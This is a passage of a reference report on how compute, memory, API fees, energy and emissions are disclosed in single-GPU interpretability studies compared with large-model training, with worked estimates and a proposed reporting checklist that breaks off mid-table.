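Many exploratory runs happen in a notebook, a document in which a researcher writes and runs code a piece at a time. An open notebook can hold a model in GPU memory for days. If someone leaves one open from Friday evening to Monday morning after four hours of work, the notebook ties up the GPU for about 60 hours. The project's compute total should include all 60 hours if nobody else could use the GPU, but someone replicating the work would need only four.

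Large projects have idle hours too. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, the GPUs that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for other GPUs to generate text. Morrison and colleagues are right to count those hours, because the waiting GPUs were not available for other work.

On a shared machine, two people may run jobs on the same GPU at once. If each reports the full time, they count the same GPU-hours twice. They could divide the hours in proportion to memory or running time, but neither method is clearly right, so they need to state which they used.

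Crashed jobs often leave no results file, so an author who reconstructs total compute from saved results will miss them. A job that fails after nine hours and restarts from the beginning uses nine more hours than the saved results show. Reruns cause a similar problem, because when a researcher finds a bug and repeats an experiment, the original run becomes exploratory even though it was meant to be final.

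An AI coding agent can start a run, read the error message, change the code and try again many times in a night, and its user may see only the version that worked. Shabalin and Piotrowski used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write and review code. They also reran some experiments selectively but don't report how much compute the reruns took. Morrison and colleagues warn that automated systems for improving training methods could further raise the share of compute used for development. But an agent can also keep better records than a person if its user makes it launch every job through a script that logs when the job starts and ends.

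### What a log can recover

On a cluster, the scheduler usually records every job, including those that crashed, along with the number of GPUs each one held. The pilot hours for the chest radiograph study described at the start of this report came from these records. A desktop keeps no such record unless its owner sets one up.

A simple way to count failed and exploratory runs is to run nvidia-smi once a minute and save the time, the programs using the card, their memory and the power draw. Ninety days of readings take up 129,600 lines, or about 13 MB at 100 bytes a line. The log records crashed jobs and notebooks left open, which show up as occupied memory with little power draw. It also gives approximate peak memory and energy use. Very short runs may fall between two readings.

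The log can't show what a run was for, so the researcher or the agent has to attach an experiment name to each job at launch. They don't have to decide then whether the job is exploratory. When the paper is finished, the authors can mark the runs that produced its results and subtract their hours from the total to get the exploratory hours. The log has to start on the first day, because pilots come first and are the hardest runs to reconstruct.

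Authors who kept no log can still give a range, as long as they base both ends on something they know. Suppose a researcher spent three weeks on pilots with one GPU. Saved files account for 60 hours, so that is the lower end. The researcher is sure that the GPU never ran for more than 12 hours a day, so the upper end is 21 days at 12 hours, or 252 hours. If the reported experiments took 100 hours, the project took between 160 and 352 GPU-hours, and the exploratory share was between 38% and 72%.

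That range is wide, but a funder can see from it that pilots took at least a third of the compute. Giving only the midpoint, 156 hours of pilots, would look more precise but would be no better supported. A narrow range can also mislead if it leaves out the least certain part. Shabalin and Piotrowski's range of 1,000 to 1,200 hours varies by only 20%, but it covers only the uncertainty about the reported runs. The whole project could have used well over 1,200 hours.

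## What do interpretability papers report now?

The table below covers thirteen interpretability studies from 2025 and 2026. All name a GPU model and give some measure of time, but only a few add peak memory, API fees or the hours used for exploratory runs. The studies were chosen because they disclose compute, so they can't show how common disclosure is. That would require checking a random sample of interpretability papers for compute statements, and there seems to be no published survey that does this.

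Ten of the thirteen papers have come up already. Of the other three, *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to SAE training so that an SAE doesn't spread one concept over several features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an SAE generally fails to recover the true features behind a model's activations unless those features are active extremely rarely. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses cross-layer transcoders to trace the steps a language model takes to reach an answer.

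| Study | GPU | Time | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | H100, 80 GB | Hours for each group of experiments | Exploratory runs; some API fees |
| Jin and colleagues | H800 | 300 GPU-hours of training; about 1 hour to evaluate each SAE | Peak memory for training and some tests |
| Cui and colleagues | RTX 3090, 24 GB | About 30 minutes per toy model | Time covers training and evaluation |
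| Ameisen and colleagues | H100 | 210 and 3,844 GPU-hours, both estimates | FLOP; assumed utilisation |
| Wang and colleagues | Two A800s | 17 hours to train 30 SAEs; 15 hours of steering per SAE | Peak memory; API fees |
| Nainani and colleagues | Four A40s | 250 GPU-hours | Split between attribution and steering |
| Grandien and colleagues | RTX A6000 | About 290 GPU-hours | Split between training and evaluation |
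| *SAEBench* | RTX 3090 | 110 minutes of tests per SAE | Time for preparation |
| Roy and colleagues | RTX 5090 | About 14 hours | Time per stage and seed |
| Bolik and colleagues | Four RTX 3090s | About 10 days | About 7 more days of exploratory runs |
| *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* | A40, A100 and H100 | 500 A100-hours | 100 more A100-hours of exploratory runs |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | H200 | 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours | Total excludes exploratory runs |
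| Balagansky and colleagues | H100 | About 20 GPU-days | Total includes exploratory runs |

The last column lists only the most useful extra details, so a paper may give figures that are not in its row. The times can't be ranked because the cards and units differ.

The compute appendices of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and *C2R* don't report energy use. As with Roy and colleagues' study, readers can only estimate it from the hours and the card's rated power.

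### Adding up the hours

The most detailed account of hours in the table is the one in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which tests whether the scores in SAEBench can tell better SAEs from worse ones. Some of its SAEs learned from a language model's activations and others from artificial activations, for which the true features are known. Its appendix itemises the work:

| Work | H100-hours |
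|---|---|
| Train 4 SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each | 48 |
| Train 12 SAEs on 300 million tokens each | 36 |
| Train 35 SAEs on artificial activations | 12 to 18 |
| Repeat the tests on 4 published SAEs with new random seeds | 40 |
| Test the 16 language-model SAEs at intermediate points in training | 500 to 650 |
| Test the SAEs trained on artificial activations | 60 |

These add up to about 700 to 850 hours, though the appendix doesn't give the total. According to the appendix, the whole project took two to three times as much compute as the reported work, or 1,400 to 2,550 hours, so exploratory runs took between half and two-thirds of the compute. The appendix also describes these runs, which included other sparsity levels and batch sizes, and gives the reason the paper omits them, which is that they did not change the findings. A newcomer can use this description to judge which of the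 runs a new project would need.

The itemised figures mostly agree with the rest of the paper. The appendix describes the 40 hours of repeated tests as four SAEs, five seeds and six tests, or 120 runs. But the RAVEL test in SAEBench works only with Gemma-2-2B, and two of the four SAEs belong to other models, so there were 110 runs. The average is about 22 minutes per run, within the 5 to 40 minutes that the appendix gives for most of the tests.

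The total also omits two pieces of work, though neither would change it much. The study trained 15 more SAEs on variants of the artificial activations, which would add 5 to 7.5 hours at the stated speed. It also tested deliberately damaged SAEs, for which the appendix lists no hours.

A replicator could skip part of the intermediate tests, which are one of the larger items. The 244 snapshots in these tests include one of each of the 16 SAEs before any training, and the analysis leaves these out. If the author ran all the tests on these 16 snapshots, as the appendix's count implies, that took about 33 to 43 hours.

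The appendix gives times for individual tests, so a reader can work out how much longer a more reliable comparison takes. In the study, the same SAE got slightly different scores with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.009 on a test of how well a single feature can detect a topic. If a researcher tests two SAEs once each, their scores must differ by more than about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. With five runs each, the study's formula lowers this threshold to 0.013. (The text beside the formula gives a multiplier that would make it 0.009, but the formula doesn't support that.) Each run takes 20 to 40 minutes, so testing both SAEs five times takes 3.3 to 6.7 hours, compared with 40 to 80 minutes for testing each once.

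Jin and colleagues report a total of 300 GPU-hours for all their SAE training, but their GPU budget doesn't include the number of SAEs trained. Their main comparison has 20, from five designs at four levels of sparsity. If the total covered only these, they took an average of 15 GPU-hours each. Checking that the results hold across random seeds required at least 16 more, which would lower the average to about eight GPU-hours. They also trained SAEs on two larger language models, on another layer of Gemma-2-2B and on other texts, so the average must have been lower still.

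Someone who wants to train just one SAE with the new penalty has to use the rules for estimating compute. Each SAE in the main comparison has 65,536 features, or about 302 million parameters, and was trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B. Training one takes 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if every token gets a full forward pass. A card with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100, would finish in about 2.4 hours at 40% utilisation. The difference between 2.4 and 15 hours can determine whether a student runs the experiment overnight or has to book a cluster.

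The total also combines all five designs, although part of the argument for the penalty is that it adds little training time. Jin and colleagues describe the extra time as negligible, and slightly more than the less than 10% added by a similar method. Separate hours for SAEs with and without the penalty would let readers check this.

Cui and colleagues report that training and evaluating one toy model takes about 30 minutes, so a reader has to supply the number of models to estimate the total run time. The toy experiments compare two types of SAE at a range of sparsity levels. If there were ten levels, the 20 models would take about ten hours on one card. The 30-minute figure can't be used to estimate the run time of the paper's other experiments, which include 36 SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers, as well as SAEs on Llama-3-8B and on an image classifier.

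### What the memory figures reveal

Jin and colleagues are unusual in this group because they report memory by task as well as time. Training peaked at 65 GB. For a trained SAE, they give these figures:

| Test | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| How well the SAE rebuilds the activations | 30 min | Up to 50 GB |
| Whether people could understand the features | 10 min | About 15 GB |
| Whether features split or absorb one another | 10 min | About 15 GB |
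| Whether features can change one attribute and leave others alone | 15 min | Not given |

A student with a 24 GB card could download an SAE and run the second and third tests at home, but would need to rent a larger card or change the code to run the first. If the paper had given only one peak memory figure for the whole project, the student would have had to find this out by trial and error.

The 65 GB peak is harder to interpret. Gemma-2-2B takes 5.2 GB in 16-bit numbers, and training the SAE with Adam in 32-bit numbers takes another 4.8 GB. The other 55 GB could be activations waiting for use or the working memory of large batches, both of which a researcher can cut. The peak may instead come from one of the 8-billion-parameter models, where the model and SAE together take about 25 GB. The GPU budget doesn't identify the run that reached 65 GB, so a reader with a 48 GB card can't tell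 whether the main experiment would fit.

The paper does explain how its method avoids using too much memory. The penalty depends on how similar each feature's direction is to those of the others. Comparing all 65,536 features at once would produce a table of 4.3 billion numbers, or 17 GB in 32-bit format. The code instead shuffles the features into eight blocks of 8,192 and compares only features in the same block. The eight tables together need about 2 GB, and because the blocks change every time, similar features eventually land in the same one. The code also computes the penalty only once every five training steps to save time. A replicator who overlooked the blocks could run out of memory on a card that would otherwise be large enough.

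The card's memory is a very poor guide to what the toy models of Cui and colleagues need. Each SAE has 20 inputs and 200 features and uses the same weights to encode and decode, so it has 4,000 weights. Training it with Adam would take 64 kilobytes for the weights, their derivatives and the running averages, which any laptop can hold. The GPU was probably idle between instructions for most of the half-hour, because each instruction takes little time on a network this small. A reader who sees "NVIDIA 3090 GPU with 24GB" might still conclude that they need such a card.

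### Fees for outside models

Running a paper's code can require payments that GPU-hours don't include. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports about $30 in OpenAI fees for automated labelling, which covers only the tests it repeated with new seeds. Those tests labelled features from each of four SAEs five times with features chosen at random and five times with a fixed set. The $30 paid for 40 rounds of labelling at about $0.75 each, or 20 at about $1.50 if the total excludes the fixed set.

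The study also used automated labelling on the 244 snapshots, which would have cost between $180 and $370 at the same prices. That is several times the fee mentioned in the appendix, so a student's budget of $30 would not cover repeating the whole study. Labelling would still cost much less than the GPU time for testing the snapshots, which would come to $1,000 to $1,300 at the $2 per hour assumed earlier.

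Jin and colleagues don't include fees in their GPU budget, although they used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, in their evaluation. They labelled 128 features per SAE, with one request to describe each feature and one to test the description. This takes 256 requests per SAE, or 5,120 for the 20 SAEs in the main comparison. They then rescored all the SAEs with the larger GPT-5 to check that the choice of judge didn't affect the results.

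Sample size matters as much as the price per request. SAEBench labels 1,000 features by default, nearly eight times as many, which is one reason the 10 minutes that Jin and colleagues report for this test can't be compared directly with times from other studies. They acknowledge that depending on a commercial model makes their results harder to reproduce. The price may change or the model may become unavailable, but the number of requests is still useful for planning.

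### Estimates from the large laboratories

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train a cross-layer transcoder on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a transcoder with 2 million features trained on 1 billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 210 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. For the 9-billion-parameter model, a transcoder with 5 million features trained on 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 3,844 H100-hours.

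With a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the earlier formula linking FLOP and GPU-hours gives 211 and 3,833 hours, so both conversions are right to within 1%.

The FLOP figures also agree with the training rule. The smaller Gemma model has 26 layers and 2,304 activations per token at each layer. Each feature has one list of 2,304 input weights, plus a list of output weights for its own layer and each later one. If the features are spread evenly across layers, they average 13.5 output lists each. Two million features then have 2,000,000 × 14.5 × 2,304 = 66.8 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as the model itself. Multiplying by six and by a billion tokens gives 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The same calculation for the larger model, with 42 layers and 3,584 activations per token, gives 7.3 × 10²¹. Both results are about 5% above the published estimates.

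These estimates cover only training the transcoder. Running the smaller model over a billion tokens to collect the activations adds about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or just over 1%. In the earlier example of a single SAE, collecting activations took about eleven times as much compute as training. Training takes most of the compute here because a cross-layer transcoder has so many parameters.

A single GPU couldn't do this training, even though 210 hours is only about nine days on one card. The 66.8 billion parameters take 134 GB in 16-bit numbers, more than an 80 GB H100 can hold. Training them with Adam in 32-bit numbers takes about 1.07 TB, which would fill 14 of these cards. Saving the inputs and outputs of all 26 layers for a billion tokens would also take 240 TB of disk space. Ameisen and colleagues describe how they split the features across many chips and load stored activations from a distributed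 file system, but they give no memory figure beside the hours, so a reader who looked only at the hours could start a project that can't run.

The 50% utilisation may also be optimistic for a small group. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each. By the same rules for estimating compute, that training ran at between 12% and 21% of an H100's peak, depending on whether the forward pass stopped at the middle layer. At those rates the smaller transcoder would take 500 to 875 hours. Its larger matrices should keep a GPU busier than an SAE's do, but the cards also have to exchange partial results for every batch. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a cross-layer transcoder needs far more network bandwidth than separate transcoders do, and advise spending more time optimising the network code. They also point out that code which skips inactive features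 could greatly reduce the arithmetic, though they had not written such code themselves.

Neither estimate covers the training behind the paper's own results. Anthropic trained its transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Readers can't convert these figures to FLOP without Haiku's number of layers and activations per layer, which Anthropic has not made public.

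The result depends heavily on what the reader assumes about Haiku's layers. The Haiku run had 15 times as many features as the smaller Gemma example and 16 times as many tokens. If Haiku had the same layers as that model, the run would have taken 240 times the compute, or about 50,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. With the layers of the larger Gemma model, it would have taken about 123,000. These figures show that the Gemma examples are a poor guide to the scale of the original research, but they can't be treated as estimates of the compute Anthropic used. For outsiders who want to try the method, the Gemma examples are more useful than Haiku's true compute figure would be, because they can download Gemma but can't train a transcoder on Haiku.

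*Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs, reports using over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the training rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Gemma Scope* therefore used at least a fifth of that, 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would take one H100 about 35,000 hours at 50% utilisation. The project also stored about 20 PiB of activations, nearly 10,000 times the 2.3 TB in the earlier example of one SAE.

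A comparison with GPT-3 conveys the scale to people who know that model, but everyone else has to look up two numbers before they can use it. It also reveals little about the compute used to train any one SAE in the collection, but few people need to know that, because Google DeepMind released the SAEs so that others would not have to train them. Two of the four published SAEs in the seed tests above came from *Gemma Scope*. That study's 700 to 850 hours do not include their training, which a group that wanted similar SAEs for a model with no public collection would have to do itself.

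### Research published without a conference

Conference checklists apply only to papers submitted to a conference. *Circuit Tracing* appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for its interpretability research, so no checklist required its compute estimates. The independent engineer who timed the Jacobian lens gave the card, the seconds per prompt and the total FLOP. Work published outside a conference can include useful compute figures, but in both cases the disclosure was voluntary.

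Interpretability researchers also publish on forums, and conference papers build on those posts. BatchTopK, for example, is an SAE design that fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch, so some tokens can have more than others. Cui and colleagues cite it as a 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites a preprint of the same work. Jin and colleagues base their main experiments on BatchTopK. Their 300 GPU-hours cover the SAEs they trained with it, but the compute used for trial and error on the original design would be known only if its inventors had reported it.

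None of the thirteen studies in the table is a forum post, so the table can't show whether posts disclose less than papers do. A fair comparison would also have to allow for length. A post about an afternoon's experiment may need only one sentence on compute, giving details such as the card and the hours. That sentence could be more informative to its readers than the 300 hours reported in *C2R* are to someone who wants to train a single SAE.

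## How does this compare with research that trains large models?

The available counts of compute disclosures cover whole conferences, which publish interpretability papers, papers on training large models and many papers on other topics. They measure how often machine learning authors disclose anything about compute. To learn what large developers report, a reader has to look at what they published about individual models.

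### How often authors report compute, energy and carbon

Chiu counted disclosures in 1,000 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of these, 57.3% included some information about compute, 9.0% reported energy figures and 5.9% reported carbon figures. The share with all three is 1.4% in the chart on Chiu's slides but 1.8% in the text beside it. The slides also open by saying that only 1.8% of the papers report their carbon footprint, which contradicts the 5.9%. That 1.8% is probably the share with all three, mislabelled.

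Fifty-nine papers gave a carbon figure, but at most 18 of them also gave both compute and energy. Readers can't fully check the carbon figures in the other 41 or more, because those papers left out at least one of the quantities behind them.

Chiu compares the 57.3% with 17% in 2019, which would mean that compute reporting had more than tripled. The 17% comes from the sample of 100 NeurIPS papers that Henderson and colleagues examined, but it covers only one type of compute information. Henderson and colleagues counted each type separately:

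| Information in the paper | Share of the 2019 sample |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 46% |
| Run time | 45% |
| Amount of computation, such as FLOP, GPU-hours or parameters | 17% |
| Energy | 1% |
| Carbon | 0% |

If Chiu's category includes papers that only name their GPU, the matching share for 2019 is at least 46%, and the rise is at most 11 percentage points. There may have been no rise, because some papers in the 2019 sample may have given a run time without naming the hardware, and the share that gave either could have been above 57.3%. If the category instead requires both hardware and run time, the 2019 share could be anything up to 45%. A sample of 100 also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points for a share near 50%.

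The increases in energy and carbon reporting are smaller but better supported. In the 2019 sample, one paper in 100 reported energy and none reported carbon, so the true rates that year are unlikely to have been above about 5% and 4% respectively. Both 2025 rates are higher. The comparison assumes that the two surveys used similar definitions. Henderson and colleagues counted a paper even if it gave the figure for only some of its experiments, and they replaced any paper that had no experiments. If Chiu kept purely theoretical papers in the sample, the 2025 rates are too low by comparison.

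The best evidence that compute reporting has become more common comes from natural language processing (NLP). In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the GPUs named in 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences. The share of papers that named an identifiable GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share that also gave the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. They applied the same method to every year, so their figures can be compared across years, unlike Chiu's.

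Chen and colleagues also checked 240 of the papers that reported GPUs, 15 from each conference in each year, for any information about how much computing the experiments used, such as a duration, a number of runs or a count of tokens. Of these, 92 papers (38%) included some, but it was too varied to convert to GPU-hours without further assumptions.

About half of the papers named an identifiable GPU, so roughly one NLP paper in five both named its GPU and gave some sign of how much it was used. This estimate may be low, because Chen and colleagues inspected only the passages about GPUs and would have missed a run time given elsewhere. All thirteen interpretability studies in the previous section's table would meet both criteria, but only because they were chosen for their disclosures.

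These counts provide little information about very large models. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs, 36% used one or two, and only 12% used nine or more. The typical paper's largest set-up had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion FLOP per second, equal to four A100s. Most authors in the NLP count therefore worked at a scale closer to a single-GPU study than to a company training a large language model.

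Fields also differ in how much attention they give to the environment. Eimler and colleagues reviewed all 396 papers from a 2025 conference on AI in education and found that 57 (14%) considered the environmental impact of language models, though a paper can consider the impact without measuring it. These papers had no common way of reporting it.

### How authors answer the checklist

An author's answer on a conference checklist can be a poor guide to what the paper discloses, as two 2026 papers that include the NeurIPS checklist show.

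In *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, Osband (2026) answers "No" to the compute item because all the experiments are small and run on a single CPU or GPU in minutes to hours. He therefore gives no hardware model or exact times. The networks have only about 90,000 to 100,000 parameters, and many people could run them on a laptop. But Osband repeated the image experiments with 30 random seeds and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting of the method. If "minutes to hours" describes one run, the total time could be an afternoon or several weeks.

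The missing run times matter more here than in most small studies because the paper is about saving compute. Its method skips the backward pass for training examples the network would learn little from. In one comparison, it needs about a sixth of the compute of the standard method, assuming a backward pass takes four times as much compute as a forward pass. Osband states that the experiments count the passes and don't measure wall-clock time. Run times for both methods would have shown how much of the theoretical saving remains on a real GPU.

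Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026) answer "Yes" to the same item in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* and point to an appendix that describes their GPUs. The item also asks for execution times, which they say they don't report because their main contribution is theoretical.

Their answer to the previous item, on statistical significance, makes the omission harder to defend. They report no error bars, partly because repeating their training runs would involve an "infeasible computational overhead". A reviewer can't judge that claim without knowing how long one run takes. Asking for four more seeds is reasonable if a run takes two hours, but not if it takes two weeks.

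Anyone who counted the "Yes" answers would record Püttschneider and colleagues as complying and Osband as not, although neither paper gives run times that a replicator could use. Two papers can't show how common such answers are. Chen and colleagues were similarly cautious about the ACL Rolling Review checklist. To build a test set for their language model, they used authors' answers to item C1 to find the passages about hardware, but read those passages before recording anything.

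### What the developers of large models publish

For large models, the usual disclosure is a total for training, given in GPU-hours, tonnes of carbon dioxide or both. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, collected emissions figures for ten models and marked which came from the developers. Seven of them show the range of practice:

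| Model | Training emissions (tonnes) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 24.7 to 50.5 | Developer |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 539 | Developer |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 2,290 | Developer |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 8,930 | Developer |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | About 545 | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 4,240 to 18,870 | Outside estimate |
| Mistral 7B, 2023 | None | Not disclosed |

The BLOOM project, an international collaboration that built an open language model, gave two figures for its carbon emissions. The lower one covers only the electricity that the computation itself used, and the higher one adds idle equipment and the manufacture of the hardware. *Counting Carbon* (2023) warns that published carbon figures can vary widely depending on what they include. Chiu's comparison of models uses the lower figure for BLOOM, 25 tonnes, which leaves out about half of the emissions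 the project counted.

The table by Raza and colleagues lists emissions of 539 tonnes for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, while Chiu's chart gives 291 tonnes for a model of that size. Both numbers appear in Meta's own report on Llama 2, where 291 tonnes is the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model and 539 tonnes is the total for all four sizes that Meta trained.

When a developer publishes both hours and emissions, a reader can check one against the other. Raza and colleagues put the training of Llama 3 at 7.7 million GPU-hours, so its 2,290 tonnes of emissions come to about 297 grams per GPU-hour. At the American average of 384 grams per kilowatt-hour used earlier, that implies about 770 watts per GPU. This is more than the 700-watt limit of the H100 cards that Meta used, so the emissions figure must cover other equipment or be based on a more carbon-intensive grid.

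DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 but no emissions. The outside estimate of 545 tonnes comes to about 195 grams per GPU-hour, two-thirds of the Llama 3 figure. It is unclear how much of this gap is real, because estimates depend on assumptions about power. Where nobody measured the power, Raza and colleagues assume that a card draws 60% to 80% of its rated power, and using 80% instead of 60% raises an estimate by a third. DeepSeek also says that its hours exclude earlier research and ablations, the kind of work that took most of the GPU-hours in the Olmo 3 project.

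OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave neither the hardware nor the training compute. Outside estimates of GPT-4's emissions differ by a factor of more than four, far more than the uncertainty about power draw. Without GPU-hours, an estimator has to guess the amount of training as well as the power draw and the grid's carbon intensity. The table only covers models up to 2024, so it doesn't show whether developers of closed models in 2026 disclose more.

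Companies that release open models don't always report emissions either. Eight of the ten models in the full table have publicly available weights, but Raza and colleagues mark only four of those as having figures from the developer, and three of the four are Llama models from Meta. For smaller developers, *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, 2023) covers 1,417 models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and reports that the share with a carbon figure had stopped growing.

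### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market to document them. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the computational resources used for training (for example, in FLOP), the training time, and the model's energy consumption. A company that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources.

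The public doesn't necessarily see any of this. On request, the company must give the documents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and to national authorities. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance from July 2025, includes a form with fields for training time, compute and energy, but those fields are also meant for the authorities.

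A typical interpretability study falls far outside these rules. In guidelines from the same month, the European Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. By the earlier estimate, the 30 SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B took about 9.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of that threshold. *Gemma Scope* came close to it, using at least 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, but an SAE doesn't generate text by itself.

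A study that fine-tunes a language model and releases the result could come under the Act. But the guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

Raza and colleagues note that European and Californian laws may require companies with closed models to publish general sustainability reports, but they don't require emissions figures for each model's training.

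### The two kinds of disclosure, field by field

The table below compares the interpretability studies from the previous section with the large models discussed above. These examples don't show how common each practice is.

| Information | Interpretability studies | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model and time | All thirteen, in some form | GPU-hours for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3; neither for GPT-4 |
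| Peak memory | Wang and colleagues; Jin and colleagues | Rarely useful, since the run needs a cluster |
| Energy | Missing from Jin and colleagues, Roy and colleagues, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | BLOOM and Olmo 3 |
| Emissions | Missing from the same three | BLOOM, Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 |
| Exploratory runs | Separate figures in Bolik and colleagues and in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* | Counted for Olmo 3; left out for DeepSeek-V3 |
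| Use of other models | API fees in Wang and colleagues and in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | GPU-hours for generating Olmo 3's training data |

Some of these differences make sense because readers use the figures for different purposes. Repeating Llama 3's training would cost about $15 million at $2 per GPU-hour, so hardly anyone uses its GPU-hours to plan a repeat. Readers use them to compare the cost of models or estimate the environmental impact, and a total is enough for that. Someone repeating an interpretability study needs figures for single runs.

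The lack of energy figures in small studies is harder to explain by saying they wouldn't be useful. They would help readers compare SAE designs, and energy is much easier to measure on one card than across a cluster. The Olmo 3 account also gives more detail on exploratory runs than most of the interpretability studies, which give one figure for them or none.

### Why the norms differ

One possible reason is that large training runs visibly use a lot of energy, which may lead people to ask their developers for figures. Concern about energy began with large language models, and *Counting Carbon* observes that nearly all carbon accounting in machine learning has covered training. But among large models, the developers of those with the highest emissions are not the ones who disclose the most. BLOOM's developers have given a detailed account, though it has the lowest figure in the table by Raza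 and colleagues, while there is no such account for GPT-4, which may have the highest.

Regulation can't explain the disclosures for BLOOM and Llama 2, because both came before the EU adopted the AI Act. It could improve future records, since a company that has to give energy figures to the authorities must first collect or estimate them. But the company can still keep those figures out of its public reports.

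OpenAI withheld details such as the hardware and training compute from its GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety. Commercial secrecy seems to have much less effect on ordinary conference papers. Chen and colleagues compared NLP papers with and without authors from industry, adjusting for year, conference, topic and other kinds of collaboration. Papers with industry authors were 0.9 percentage points less likely to name an identifiable GPU, with a 95% interval from 4.5 points less likely to 2.7 points more likely. The data rule out a large difference in reporting in either direction, though papers with industry authors did report more powerful hardware.

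Some evidence suggests that authors report what venues request. GPU reporting in NLP rose over a period when conferences were asking for it. ICML papers in 2025 gave compute information over six times as often as energy, which neither of the checklists described earlier includes in its compute item. Both patterns also fit simpler explanations, such as authors copying the appendices of earlier papers or finding hours easier to record than energy.

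Differences between conferences suggest that rules only partly explain whether papers report their hardware. In the count by Chen and colleagues, 55% of papers at EMNLP and 50% at ACL named an identifiable GPU, compared with 31% at NAACL, the North American conference. All three belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics, so their rules are unlikely to differ enough to explain a gap that large. Timing could explain part of the gap, because NAACL took place in only four of the six years.

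A stricter rule might have more effect. Eimler and colleagues suggest that conferences could require sustainability figures for submission, as many already require anonymity. Chiu would start with optional fields, then publish overall statistics, and ask for full reporting only for large runs. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) advocates carbon reporting for all research, which would include single-GPU studies that Chiu's final stage would probably exempt.

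Some authors believe that small runs don't need their compute reported, as Osband's answer to the NeurIPS checklist shows, but nobody seems to have measured how many hold this view. The NLP data can't be used to find out, because we don't know how large the experiments were in papers that don't report compute.

For carbon emissions, the belief is reasonable, because a researcher would reduce emissions more by skipping one flight than by measuring the power draw of an SAE. Henderson and colleagues cite an estimate that travel to a conference emits about 801 kilograms per participant. About 260 studies like the one on the RTX 5090 would emit the same amount, even if the card had run at full power on the German grid.

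Raza and colleagues disagree that small runs are negligible, because many of them can add up. Their example is the models that other people have made from Llama 3. They count 146 of these, at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each, and conclude that together they took between half and three times as much compute as training Llama 3 itself. Their numbers don't support this. Even if all 146 had taken 500 GPU-hours, the total would be 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the 7.7 million used to train Llama 3. Reaching half would take 7,700 models at 500 GPU-hours each. There may be that many undocumented models.

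This arithmetic doesn't affect the case for reporting hardware and run time to help others repeat the work. Osband's experiments would be among the easiest to document, since they took a few minutes or hours on one machine and a single sentence could list the times.

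## What should a single-GPU safety study state?

*Beyond State-of-the-Art* states in one sentence that its training examples ran for one hour on an RTX 4060 Ti with 16 GB of memory, but that 8 GB is enough. From this, a reader with an older gaming card knows that they can try the examples.

Most interpretability studies have several stages with different compute needs, so they have to report more detail. The fields below are divided into a minimum set and an extended set. This division is this reference's own proposal, based on the NeurIPS, ACL Rolling Review and CVPR checklists. The minimum set is for readers deciding whether they can repeat a study and what resources they would need. The extended set is for readers who have repeated it and got a different result, or who want to compare energy use.

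### The minimum set

| Field | What a reader can do with it | Cheapest way to record it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model and memory | Find a similar card and interpret the hours | Copy both from nvidia-smi |
| Number format | Work out the memory for the parameters and the card's peak speed | Copy the setting from the script |
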